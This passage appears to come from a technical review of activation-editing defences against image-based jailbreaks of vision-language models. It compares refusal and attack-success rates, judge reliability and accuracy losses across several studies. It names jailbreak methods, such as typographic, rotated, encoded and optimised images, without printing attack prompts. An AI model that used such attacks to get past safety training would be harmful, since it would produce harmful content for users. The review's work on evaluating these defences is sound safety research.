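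The text refusal direction (CMRM-like) and the jailbreak-specific direction (ShiftDC-like) also worked. Averaged over the 15 combinations, ABL_POS gained 22 points, CMRM-like 17 and ShiftDC-like 26, while the random edit lost 1. These results show that the direction matters, but not that the average image shift is the best one to remove. An emphatic written instruction to ignore the image did about as well, gaining an average of 27 points, but a plainer version gained only about 8.

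### Three runs of the same edit

The average gain of 22 points is about half the 41 points that the same edit achieved in the main experiment. The figures differ because the 22 points come from a second run, in which Yin and colleagues compared the defences. The results by test set must come from this run too, because they include defences that the main experiment left out, and their average gain, weighted by the number of prompts, is 21 points.

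The disagreement is clearest for LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 16, where there is also a third figure from the test of different strengths.

| Run | Prompts | Image, no edit | ABL_POS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 63 | 0.159 | 0.619 | +0.460 |
| Comparison of defences | 63 | 0.159 | 0.349 | +0.190 |
| Strength test, at strength 1 | 40 | 0.100 | 0.325 | +0.225 |

The mix of calibration and held-out prompts in this run is unlikely to explain the second figure, although Yin and colleagues give it as the reason. A direction should work at least as well on the prompts it came from, so including them should raise the refusal rate or leave it unchanged. If half of the prompts were held-out ones with a refusal rate of 0.619, the average would fall to 0.349 only if the calibration prompts had a rate of about 0.08, which is lower than the rate with no edit.

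Both runs also had the same refusal rate, 10 of 63 prompts, without an edit and with the random edit. This suggests that both runs used the same prompts but that the edit differed. Its size may have changed, since the main experiment got roughly the result that the strength test would predict for an edit more than one and a half times as large. The two runs might also have computed the direction from different prompts. The paper mentions no such difference and does not explain the third figure.

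For this model and layer, a gain of about 20 points is the safer estimate, because two of the three runs gave that result. For the other models, there are only two runs to compare. Pixtral-12B's gain at its early layer was similar in both runs (29 points, then 28), but Qwen2-VL-2B's gain at its late layer fell from 79 points to 23.

The main experiment tested only ABL_POS and the random control, so it can't support Yin and colleagues' further claim that the two runs rank the defences in the same order. The second run also showed an advantage for ABL_POS over the control. Its refusal rate was higher in 14 of the 15 combinations and tied in the other, though some of the differences were small.

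### Keywords and judges

The scoring method changes the results even more than the choice of run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a typical keyword judge, which counts an answer as a successful jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and doesn't begin with an error or a block from the provider. This method costs nothing and always gives the same result, which made it practical for about 215,000 answers. But it misses refusals phrased in unusual words, and it counts a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer contains one of the phrases.

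Short phrases make the second error more likely. The list in the study by Wei and colleagues includes "As an", which matches "As an AI" but also "As an example".

Yin and colleagues check only the first generated token for refusal keywords, so their test doesn't cover the rest of the answer. A model can apologise and then comply, or begin neutrally and decline in the next sentence.

They checked the results with an AI judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which labelled each response as refusing or complying. The judge agreed with the keyword labels only 43% of the time, less than the 50% expected from a coin toss, because the two methods use very different criteria for refusal. With an image and no edit, the models refused 11% to 32% of the prompts according to the keywords, but 81% to 95% according to the judge.

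If the judge was right, the images had caused few failures, so the edit had little to fix. That would explain why the average gain shrank from 41 points to 8. The edit could still have removed a large share of those failures. If the judge's starting refusal rate averaged 88%, for instance, a gain of 8 points would remove two-thirds of them. The judge also found more refusals with ABL_POS than with no edit in 14 of the 15 combinations, and more than with the random edit in 13. The random edits lowered the judge's measured refusal rate by 0.4 points on average.

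With either judge, the results support the claim that the direction matters. The estimated size of the benefit changes with the judge, and neither scoring method gives a believable figure for it.

Results from Liu and colleagues give good reason to doubt the judge's high starting rates, at least for LLaVA. They used the same judge model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on VLSafe, where harmless photos raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 2% to 61.5%. Nearly all of those requests would have passed Yin and colleagues' selection rule. Llama can therefore detect a large failure. The difference may come from the prompts, the judge's instructions or the amount of text it read, but the paper's cross-reference to these details is broken.

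For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, other evidence is closer to the judge's results. In the comparison of defences, keyword matching found refusals for only 32% to 42% of the jailbreak prompts when the model was unedited. But Wei and colleagues, using their own prompts and judges, found harmful answers to only 11% to 17% of theirs. Many answers may be neither obvious refusals nor harmful, since the model might misread the picture, describe it, or give a vague and useless reply. A refusal rate doesn't distinguish these answers from successful attacks.

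The best way to settle such disputes is to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two raters labelled 300 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on whether the model had given meaningful help with the harmful request in 89% of cases. For the 97 answers with stored verdicts, the judge (Llama-Guard-3-8B) matched the raters' consensus 94.8% of the time. All five errors were safe answers that the judge had classified as successful attacks. The papers on ABL_POS, ShiftDC and JRS-Rem report no such check.

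Large effects don't always depend on the choice of judge. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their blank-image results with three judges, and every effect kept its sign, statistical significance and approximate size.

### ShiftDC's results

Zou and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. On MM-SafetyBench pictures that combine a generated image with written keywords, ShiftDC reduced the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 70.5% to 43.6%. The rate was 49.2% for the text-only questions. The rates for four other models fell from between 58.4% and 76.4% to between 34.6% and 46.2%.

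The average combines two very different results. ShiftDC worked well in the eight scenarios with clear harms, such as fraud and malware, but made almost no difference in the five on political lobbying, government decisions and professional advice.

| MM-SafetyBench scenarios, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text only | Image, no edit | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with clear harms | 22.5% | 53.3% | 10.3% |
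| Five on politics and professional advice | 92.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

This fits Zou and colleagues' expectation that the method can only reactivate refusal behaviour the language model already has. Keyword scoring may also make the second group look worse than it is. A good answer to a legal question might give general information and recommend a lawyer, but it counts as a successful attack if it contains no refusal phrase.

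For clear harms, ShiftDC brought attack success below the text-only rate. That seems to go beyond undoing the effect of the image, but the text-only questions are worded differently from the image prompts. ECSO is a closer comparison because it replaces the picture with a caption, and ShiftDC also uses the captioned request as its baseline. ECSO's attack success averaged 18.8% in the same eight scenarios. ShiftDC's was lower, so it may push the model somewhat further towards refusal than the caption alone would.

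On FigStep, the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 62.4% to 8.5%. For the other three models tested, it fell from between 12.5% and 28.7% to between 6.3% and 9.2%.

These effects are large, but Zou and colleagues report no random control, so the results don't show how much of the improvement depends on the safety direction. Random edits had almost no effect in the other two studies, which makes noise an unlikely explanation for a fall this large.

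### JRS-Rem's results

Wei and colleagues scored whole answers with the three judges that had labelled their calibration prompts: a list of refusal phrases and the safety classifiers Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and Llama-Guard-4-12B. An answer counted as a successful attack if at least two of the three classified it as harmful. They excluded the calibration prompts from the test, along with every other image for the same requests.

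The main test paired each openly harmful request with a picture that combined a generated image and harmful keywords. The third test set, RedTeam2K, contains 2,000 harmful requests in 16 categories.

| Attack success, without → with JRS-Rem | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% → 12.4% | 81.4% → 11.7% | 49.8% → 21.9% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% → 2.1% | 73.1% → 5.1% | 39.2% → 9.1% |
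| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% → 6.1% | 73.1% → 5.7% | 43.6% → 9.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9% → 2.8% | 20.6% → 3.7% | 20.5% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1% → 2.0% | 17.4% → 4.3% | 13.8% → 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4% → 0.9% | 6.0% → 2.9% | 7.0% → 3.1% |

The random control left LLaVA's attack success on HADES at 84.2%, so the effect depends on the jailbreak direction. When Wei and colleagues computed that direction from other datasets, attack success on HADES was 13.2% using MM-SafetyBench and 13.6% using RedTeam2K, so the direction doesn't have to come from HADES. This is a stronger test than holding out prompts from the same collection, because the test prompts differ in style as well as content from those used to compute the direction.

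The defence also worked against images that attackers had rotated, mirrored, encoded or optimised to cause a jailbreak. Across five such attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced success rates from 64–85% to 9–15%. It was less effective on HADES when the wording was neutral and only the picture was harmful, reducing the success rate from 67.0% to 35.3%.

The three-judge vote is a better measure than a keyword at the first step because it covers a longer stretch of the answer and two classifiers can overrule a bad keyword match. But it can count broken text as a refusal. If an edit made the model write nonsense, the keyword list would find no refusal phrase and count a successful attack, but the two classifiers would probably find nothing harmful and outvote it. Wei and colleagues don't report how many of the edited answers to harmful prompts made sense, or how each judge voted, so some of JRS-Rem's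 gains could come from broken text. ShiftDC's gains can't, because keyword scoring would count the same nonsense as a successful attack.

### Why reruns differ from the original results

Wei and colleagues also ran ShiftDC and CMRM on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On HADES, neither method came close to the improvements its own paper reports on other test sets.

| Attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B | No defence | ShiftDC | CMRM | JRS-Rem |
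|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, harmful wording | 84.9% | 72.9% | 74.5% | 12.4% |
| HADES, harm only in the picture | 67.0% | 60.4% | 52.6% | 35.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench, harmful wording | 81.4% | 45.7% | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| MM-SafetyBench, harm only in the picture | 67.2% | 38.3% | 30.1% | 19.1% |
| RedTeam2K, harmful wording | 49.8% | 42.5% | 51.0% | 21.9% |

For ShiftDC, the test set explains much of the difference. In the fourth row, which is closest to the original experiment, attack success fell by 28.9 points in the rerun, close to the original's 26.9. This is good evidence that the rerun was a fair version of ShiftDC, at least on this model.

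ShiftDC's weak results on HADES are harder to explain. It did badly there and much better on MM-SafetyBench, whether or not the wording was harmful. Wording therefore does not seem to explain the gap, even though ShiftDC corrects a misjudgement that the model may not make when the wording is harmful. ShiftDC's safety direction comes from MM-SafetyBench, so it may fit that collection better. But CMRM showed the same pattern, even though the rerun computed its correction separately for each input and used no harmful calibration data, so MM-SafetyBench's attacks may be easier to defend against.

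The results also depend on the model. On ShareGPT4V-7B, which has the same type of image encoder and language model as LLaVA, the rerun of ShiftDC cut attack success on HADES from 71.7% to 26.5%. That is a drop of 45 points, compared with 12 on LLaVA, and there is no obvious reason for the difference.

The choice of layers could be part of the answer. Zou and colleagues found that ShiftDC worked best when the edits began in the middle layers, and much less well when they covered all the layers or only the last ten. Wei and colleagues don't say which layers they edited when they ran ShiftDC.

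Liu and colleagues originally tested CMRM on VLSafe, where it reduced LLaVA's unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2%. A blank image is enough to cause most of the failures on VLSafe. HADES uses very different pictures, which show or name the harm, so a correction based on a blank image would leave that part of the attack in place.

Still, the two versions of CMRM probably differ in more than their test data. In the rerun, CMRM reduced LLaVA's accuracy on harmless science questions far more than the original paper reports. This suggests that the edits differ in size, sign or placement. A difference in sign is plausible because the published formulas contradict each other. The weak CMRM results are therefore poor evidence against the original method.

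The scoring method alone can also produce large differences between papers. ECSO edits no activations, so its results don't depend on the choice of a direction, layer or strength. Yet Zou and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 48.8% for ECSO, while Wei and colleagues measured 26.8%, both using LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench with the harmful content only in the image. The first group used keywords and averaged over scenarios, whereas the second used the three-judge vote. Both groups measured 45.8% with the AdaShield safety prompt, however. A 20-point difference between papers may therefore be weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

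Wei and colleagues tested every defence with the same prompts and judges, so scoring is unlikely to account for JRS-Rem's 60-point lead over ShiftDC on HADES. But they chose JRS-Rem's threshold using HADES results, and they don't report a similar search for the best settings of the other methods. An independent group would need to tune all three methods before anyone could say how large the lead is.

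### Models with few failures to fix

On Qwen3-VL-8B, JRS-Rem cut attack success by more than half, but the rates started at only 2.4% to 7.0%. On HADES, the rate fell by 1.5 points, or about 11 answers in a set of 750. The same relative reduction would prevent hundreds of harmful answers from LLaVA. Ordinary jailbreak sets can't show whether an edit is useful on a model like Qwen3-VL-8B, because its training already stops nearly all of the attacks.

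Stronger attacks would make a better test. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to 2% of plain harmful requests, but four ways of encoding the text raised attack success to between 17% and 63%. Adding a blank image to the encoded requests lowered attack success for three of the encodings, by as much as 12 points, and raised it by 10 points for the fourth, though that increase was just short of statistical significance.

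JRS-Rem could help little against these attacks, because it removes only the shift that an image causes, and most of their success comes from the text. A fair test would need image attacks that often succeed on a recent model. Wei and colleagues tested their rotated, encoded and optimised images only on LLaVA, ShareGPT4V and InternVL-Chat, so their results don't show how much the edit would add to a newer model's defences against strong attacks.

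## Measuring multiple-choice accuracy on harmless questions

Researchers usually check whether an edit makes a model worse at ordinary questions about pictures by running a multiple-choice test with and without the edit. The drop in accuracy is the utility loss. It is easier to measure than refusal because every question has a known answer and no judge has to interpret the response. ABL_POS and JRS-Rem barely reduced accuracy on such tests, but CMRM reduced it by up to 19 percentage points in a rerun. Some of the tests that showed little loss were too small to detect a drop of two or three points.

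### Two MMBench tests

Yin and colleagues tested their edits on MMBench at all 15 combinations of model and layer. The first test had 98 questions on Chinese culture, 14 from each of seven categories such as calligraphy, historical figures and food. They used a second test, with 190 English questions from 20 categories, to check whether the unusual topic had distorted the first result. Both tests used the directions they had computed from harmful requests.

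| Accuracy (%) | Chinese culture: text only | Unedited | ABL_POS at early / middle / late layer | English: text only | Unedited | ABL_POS at early / middle / late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.4 | 42.9 | 42.9 / 41.8 / 41.8 | 33.2 | 68.9 | 68.9 / 68.4 / 69.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.6 | 48.0 | 48.0 / 46.9 / 51.0 | 41.6 | 71.1 | 71.6 / 71.1 / 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 / 71.4 / 71.4 | 41.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 / 83.2 / 81.6 |
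| Qwen2-VL-2B | 34.7 | 66.3 | 64.3 / 66.3 / 65.3 | 34.2 | 72.1 | 71.6 / 72.6 / 73.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 24.5 | 65.3 | 67.3 / 66.3 / 68.4 | 38.9 | 78.4 | 78.4 / 75.8 / 77.9 |

On the Chinese questions, ABL_POS lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1 points, a net loss of one correct answer out of 1,470 over all 15 combinations. On the English questions, the average loss was 0.2 points, or six answers out of 2,850. The worst English result was a loss of 2.6 points for Pixtral-12B at layer 20, where correct answers fell from 149 to 144. This was also the model and layer where ABL_POS restored the most refusals in the comparison of defences. That could indicate a trade-off between restoring refusals and keeping accuracy, but a single case doesn't establish one, and the same edit gained a correct answer on the Chinese questions.

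The text-only accuracies show how the models would score if an edit left them unable to use the picture. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by 16 to 47 points, far more than ABL_POS did in any case. ABL_POS subtracts the average effect of adding an image, so it could easily have made the models ignore the picture, but this comparison rules out only severe damage. The models also answered 33% to 42% of the English questions correctly without the picture, when guessing among four options would give 25%, so some questions don't need the picture and wouldn't reveal damage to the models' vision.

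### How large a loss would go unnoticed

One question is worth about 1 point on the Chinese test and half a point on the English one. Yin and colleagues treat losses below about 2 points on the Chinese test and 1.4 on the English one as noise, but they don't explain how they chose these limits.

A better way to judge the uncertainty is to count the questions whose result changed. Let $b$ be the number that the model got right without the edit and wrong with it, and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. With $n$ questions in total,

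$$\text{loss} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the loss. Questions with the same result both times affect the interval only through $n$.

Yin and colleagues report only total accuracies, so $b$ and $c$ are unknown. Suppose an edit changed the result on four of the 98 Chinese questions, two in each direction. The measured loss would be zero and the standard error 2/98, or 2.0 points, so the 95% interval would run from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 4. The 2-point limit that Yin and colleagues use for this test seems to be one standard error under roughly this assumption. If so, the 95% interval is about twice as wide as their "noise floor".

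The next table gives the half-width of the interval for different test sizes, assuming equal numbers of changes in both directions. The approximation is rough when only a few answers change. The two larger sizes come from tests described below.

| Share of results that change | 98 questions | 190 questions | 650 questions | 4,241 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | ±2.8 points | ±2.0 | ±1.1 | ±0.4 |
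| 4% | ±4.0 | ±2.8 | ±1.5 | ±0.6 |
| 10% | ±6.3 | ±4.5 | ±2.4 | ±1.0 |

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) published paired counts that can help in choosing a realistic row. It studied how to make models decline questions that can't be answered from a picture. Three models and further-trained versions of them answered 650 questions from MMMU, a college-level test covering many subjects. After one kind of training, InternVL3-2B got 19 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 19 right that it had got wrong, so its accuracy stayed the same even though 38 results changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 42 correct answers and gained 28 after the same training, which changed its accuracy by −2.2 points, with an interval from −4.8 to +0.5. Across the 12 trained versions, between 0.3% and 10.8% of results changed.

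Suresh and colleagues also tested an activation edit that adds a refusal direction instead of removing one. The direction is the average activation for unanswerable questions that the model declined, minus the average for those it answered. They applied the edit to the last prompt token and every generated token.

| | Change in MMMU accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | −0.46 points | −1.38 to +0.46 |
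| InternVL3-8B | +0.31 | −0.31 to +0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.31 | −0.77 to +1.38 |

The width of these intervals implies that the edit changed the results of only about 4 to 13 questions per model, or at most 2%. This suggests that a moderate edit at one layer changes few multiple-choice answers, which would put ABL_POS near the top row of the table. But the two edits differ in direction, size and purpose. The edit from Suresh and colleagues raised refusal of unanswerable questions by 1 to 15 points, a smaller increase than ABL_POS produced in refusal of harmful requests at most of the middle and late layers in its main experiment.

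Suresh and colleagues caution that their test doesn't establish equivalence, even with the narrower intervals. An equivalence test would set the largest acceptable loss in advance, then check that the whole interval stays below it. If a developer would accept a loss of at most 1 point, both MMBench tests are too small to show that ABL_POS meets that standard for a particular model and layer. If 2% of results change and there is no measured loss, the true loss could still be nearly 3 points on the Chinese test and 2 points on the English test. If 4% change, those limits rise to about 4 and 3 points.

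Suppose the edit to Pixtral at layer 20 changed nine results, with seven correct answers lost and two gained. The interval for the 2.6-point loss would then run from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 5.7. Even if the edit lost five answers and gained none, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. This result was also the worst of 15, so chance probably explains part of the loss. The test doesn't show that the edit harms Pixtral, but it can't rule out a loss of 5 points, which would increase the model's errors by almost a quarter.

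The average across models is more certain, because chance gains and losses tend to cancel. If 4% of English results changed and the 15 combinations were independent, an average loss above about 1 point would be unlikely. The combinations aren't fully independent, since each model appears three times and all the models answered the same questions, so the true limit is somewhat higher. The results are still good evidence against a large average loss across these models, but a developer who wants to use one of them would need a larger test of that model.

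### Random edits did nearly as well

A random edit of the same size lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on the Chinese questions and 0.3 on the English ones. ABL_POS did slightly better, but the differences are too small to mean much. A careful choice of direction therefore doesn't explain its small loss, since edits of this size in arbitrary directions also lower accuracy only slightly.

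The random edits also show roughly how much the results can vary by chance. On the Chinese questions, they raised Pixtral's score by four correct answers at layer 30 and lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's by four at layer 20. A random vector shouldn't improve Pixtral's knowledge of Chinese culture, so differences of three or four questions between methods are probably due to chance. Results can differ slightly even when the method is unchanged. The written instruction to ignore the image doesn't edit any layer, but LLaVA-1.5-7B's English accuracy with it is listed as 66.8%, 67.4% and 66.8% for the three layers, a difference of one question.

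Small accuracy differences matter because Yin and colleagues use them to rank the defences. They count a method as one of the best for a given model and layer if no other method beats it on the combination of refusal and accuracy. The random edit restored almost no refusals, but it counted as one of the best methods for Pixtral at the middle and late layers because it happened to have the highest accuracy.

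The evidence that the written instruction lowers Pixtral's accuracy is also weak. Yin and colleagues prefer ABL_POS for this model partly because the instruction lowered accuracy on the Chinese questions by 4.1 points, but that is a difference of four questions, and accuracy on the larger English test did not fall. With ABL_POS, Pixtral answered five fewer English questions correctly when the method was applied at the middle layer, one fewer at the late layer and no fewer at the early layer. On these data, neither method has a clear advantage in accuracy.

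### Identical results for different directions

Another problem is that ABL_POS and the text refusal direction ("CMRM-like") had the same accuracy in all 30 cases, 15 in each test, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Two different edits will sometimes lead to the same number of correct answers, especially if neither has much effect, but the jailbreak-specific direction ("ShiftDC-like") matched ABL_POS in only 8 of the 30 cases, and the random edit matched it in 11.

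In the refusal runs, the two directions usually gave different results. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, the model refused 34.9% of harmful prompts with ABL_POS and 15.9% with the text refusal direction. Yin and colleagues checked whether the two directions had become identical at any layer and found that they hadn't. They don't mention the identical multiple-choice accuracies.

If the accuracy runs used a different direction for each method, someone may have copied a column of results. If both columns show ABL_POS, there is no accuracy result for the text refusal direction. The reverse is also possible, which would leave no result for ABL_POS. Until someone checks the code, the CMRM-like column deserves little weight, and the ABL_POS column is somewhat doubtful too.

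The duplicate also contradicts one of the paper's main conclusions, that only ABL_POS keeps utility loss within the noise for every model family. In the same tables, the CMRM-like edit's loss is identical to that of ABL_POS for every family.

The accuracy runs also used a fixed edit size, the average for the harmful calibration prompts, instead of scaling the edit to each prompt. A harmless question with a small image shift would therefore get a larger edit than under the per-prompt rule, and one with a large shift would get a smaller edit. Nobody has measured how this affects accuracy. A fair test would apply the same rule to harmful requests and harmless questions, since a deployed model would receive both.

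### Larger losses for CMRM and ShiftDC

Wei and colleagues tested five defences on much larger question sets. Their ScienceQA test has 4,241 school science questions, of which 2,017 include a picture. MME has two yes-or-no questions for each image. The score for each of its 14 subtasks is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so the maximum total is 2,800.

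| ScienceQA accuracy (%) / MME score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | ShareGPT4V-7B | InternVL-Chat-19B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64.0 / 1754.9 | 62.7 / 1895.8 | 81.4 / 2022.7 |
| AdaShield (safety prompt) | 39.5 / 1292.3 | 39.6 / 1548.5 | 78.6 / 1917.2 |
| ECSO (caption replaces image) | 57.8 / 1505.9 | 55.4 / 1516.5 | 69.3 / 1609.8 |
| CMRM | 45.2 / 679.8 | 43.7 / 701.5 | 70.2 / 639.7 |
| ShiftDC | 64.1 / 1573.0 | 63.1 / 1730.1 | 81.9 / 1814.8 |
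| JRS-Rem | 64.0 / 1754.9 | 62.7 / 1895.8 | 81.4 / 2022.7 |

CMRM lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's ScienceQA accuracy from 64.0% to 45.2%, a drop too large to be chance on thousands of questions. More than half of the questions have no picture, so the overall drop may understate the damage. If the rerun applied CMRM only to questions with pictures, accuracy on those must have fallen by about 40 points.

CMRM's three MME scores are worse still, all close to 700. Random guessing would score about 1,050, with half of the answers right and both answers right for a quarter of the images. Answering "yes" every time would score 700, because each image has one question whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". The edited models may therefore have given nearly the same answer to every question. But LLaVA could still write coherent text with CMRM, since the judges found harmful answers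 to 74.5% of HADES prompts. Perhaps the edit damaged the model's use of the picture, which it doesn't need for a HADES request that states the harm in words.

The rerun probably differed from the method Liu and colleagues designed, so these results are weak evidence about the original CMRM. They are better evidence that an implementation of this idea can severely damage a model.

ShiftDC preserved accuracy on ScienceQA but lowered the MME score by 182 points with LLaVA-1.5-7B, 166 with ShareGPT4V and 208 with InternVL-Chat. The MME score is the sum of 28 percentages, so the drop with LLaVA-1.5-7B averages 6.5 points on each. In the original ShiftDC paper, Zou and colleagues found almost no change on MME in any of four models, with a largest drop of about 3 points. The two sets of results also differ for the other defences.

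| Change in MME score, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Zou and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score without defence | 1863.1 | 1754.9 |
| AdaShield | −9.1 | −462.6 |
| ECSO | −25.0 | −249.0 |
| ShiftDC | +0.5 | −181.9 |

AdaShield only adds text to the prompt, so the choice of layers or directions can't explain why it lowered the score by 9 points in one paper and 463 in the other. The unedited model also scored 108 points lower in the second paper, which suggests that the two groups worded the questions or scored the answers differently. AdaShield tells the model to examine the image and the request step by step, so the model's answers might not begin with "yes" or "no", and a strict scoring rule would then mark many of them wrong. The same difference could account for some of ShiftDC's loss. The rest could come from how Wei and colleagues implemented ShiftDC, but not from the source of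 the captions, because LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote its own in both studies.

One possible explanation for the gap between ShiftDC's ScienceQA and MME results is that the edit makes the model slightly more inclined to say "no". This would directly lower the MME score, because half of the correct answers are "yes", but it wouldn't affect choices between lettered options in the same way. Wei and colleagues could test this by counting the "yes" and "no" answers before and after the edit. ShiftDC's effect on MME is uncertain, but in both papers it lowered the score less than AdaShield or ECSO did on this model.

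### JRS-Rem with different thresholds

JRS-Rem left the ScienceQA and MME scores of five models unchanged to the last published digit, probably because it acts only when the normalised shift exceeds a threshold. Wei and colleagues tested this by varying the threshold on three models. A threshold of 1.0 turns the defence off, and 0.2 is the standard setting. The first three results columns give attack success rates in per cent.

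| Model and threshold | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | ScienceQA accuracy (%) | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 1.0 | 84.9 | 81.4 | 49.8 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| 0.5 | 51.8 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| 0.3 | 16.4 | 13.8 | 29.8 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| 0.2 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 21.9 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| 0.1 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 21.3 | 61.1 | 1754.9 |
| 0.0 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 20.9 | 59.3 | 1750.3 |
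| ShareGPT4V-7B, 1.0 | 71.7 | 73.1 | 39.2 | 62.7 | 1895.8 |
| 0.5 | 53.9 | 37.2 | 30.1 | 62.7 | 1895.8 |
| 0.3 | 13.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 62.7 | 1895.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 62.7 | 1895.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 62.4 | 1895.8 |
| 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 62.2 | 1895.8 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B, 1.0 | 31.7 | 73.1 | 43.6 | 81.4 | 2022.7 |
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 38.2 | 15.9 | 81.4 | 2022.7 |
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 81.4 | 2022.7 |
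| 0.2 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 9.6 | 81.4 | 2022.7 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 80.2 | 2013.1 |
| 0.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 77.3 | 2005.9 |

At a threshold of zero, LLaVA's ScienceQA accuracy fell 4.7 points to 59.3%, while attack success on HADES was only 1 point lower than at the standard setting. InternVL-Chat lost 4.1 points, but ShareGPT4V lost only 0.5. Even at zero, the gate still blocks edits when the shift points away from the jailbreak direction. Editing those cases too might change accuracy further.

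A question without a picture has no image shift, so JRS-Rem can't change the answer. LLaVA's loss therefore matters more than it first appears, because all of it must come from the 2,017 questions with pictures, where accuracy falls by about 10 points. This method needs its gate to protect harmless questions, even though it removes only the part of the shift along a well-chosen direction.

Many harmless prompts have a normalised shift above 0.1, although Wei and colleagues claim that it is usually lower. When they lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, LLaVA lost 2.9 points, or about 120 correct answers. Each of those questions must have had a normalised shift between 0.1 and 0.2 at one or more layers. The average shift for harmless prompts may still be well below 0.1.

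Wei and colleagues used LLaVA's results on HADES and ScienceQA to choose the threshold of 0.2, so LLaVA's perfect score on ScienceQA isn't an independent test. The other two models provide some confirmation, because their accuracy also began to fall only at thresholds below 0.2.

Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest model Wei and colleagues tested, was an exception. With the standard threshold, its ScienceQA accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.3% and its MME score from 2030.1 to 2015.2. The 1.5-point loss on ScienceQA's 4,241 questions is probably real, since the confidence interval would be only about ±1.0 even if 10% of the results had changed. The loss amounts to about 64 more wrong answers, or about 3 points on the questions with pictures. This model also had the least to gain from the defence. A higher threshold might avoid the loss, but they didn't report a threshold sweep for this model.

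### Why a letter answer can survive an edit

ABL_POS can change refusal rates by tens of points while hardly affecting multiple-choice accuracy. None of these studies tested why, so the explanations here are inferences from how the models work.

A multiple-choice answer depends only on which letter gets the highest score. Suppose a model gives options A to D scores of 2, 7, 3 and 1, and an edit changes each score by at most 1.5. B still wins, since its score can't fall below 5.5 and no other can rise above 4.5. If B had started at 4.2 and C at 4.0, the same edit could easily put C ahead. A moderate edit should therefore change answers only on questions where the top scores were already close. The model is often wrong on those questions, so some changes will correct its answers and partly offset the new errors. This would explain why even random edits sometimes raised accuracy.

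Refusal may be more sensitive to the edit than multiple-choice accuracy because a harmful request with an image can leave the model close to the boundary between refusing and answering. A small shift towards refusal could then change the first word of the response. On a harmless question about a painting, words that begin a refusal would score far below the answer letters, so the same shift wouldn't change the response. Researchers could check this by comparing the scores of the top answer letter and the most likely refusal word before and after the edit.

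The number of edited layers probably matters too. After an edit at one layer, later layers can recover what the answer needs from the image tokens. CMRM edits every layer, which leaves less opportunity for this recovery. JRS-Rem can also edit many layers, but its gate usually prevents that on harmless questions. The ABL_POS results at the early layers fit this explanation, since gains and losses added up to zero in both MMBench tests, but the numbers are too small to show a trend.

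Removing a direction can also lower accuracy on questions whose subject overlaps with it. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from text-only models, accuracy fell most clearly on TruthfulQA, which includes subjects close to those that models refuse. The same edit can therefore lower accuracy on one test but not another, and results on questions about Chinese paintings or school science may be a poor guide to how an edit affects questions about medicines or weapons.

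Accuracy can also hide a loss of confidence. If the probability of the correct letter falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still correct and accuracy doesn't change. Recording that probability for each question would show such changes and probably detect a small loss with fewer questions than measuring accuracy requires. Yin and colleagues themselves describe multiple-choice accuracy as a coarse measure, which may miss less fluent writing or answers that fit the picture less well.

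## Checking open-ended answers and false refusals

An edit can leave multiple-choice accuracy unchanged and still make a model worse to use. A model that correctly answers a multiple-choice question about a painting may decline to explain a warning label. It may also miss details when it describes a photo, or write clumsier sentences, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. Tests of open-ended answers suggest that ShiftDC and JRS-Rem do little damage of this kind, but nobody has properly counted how often the edited models refuse harmless requests.

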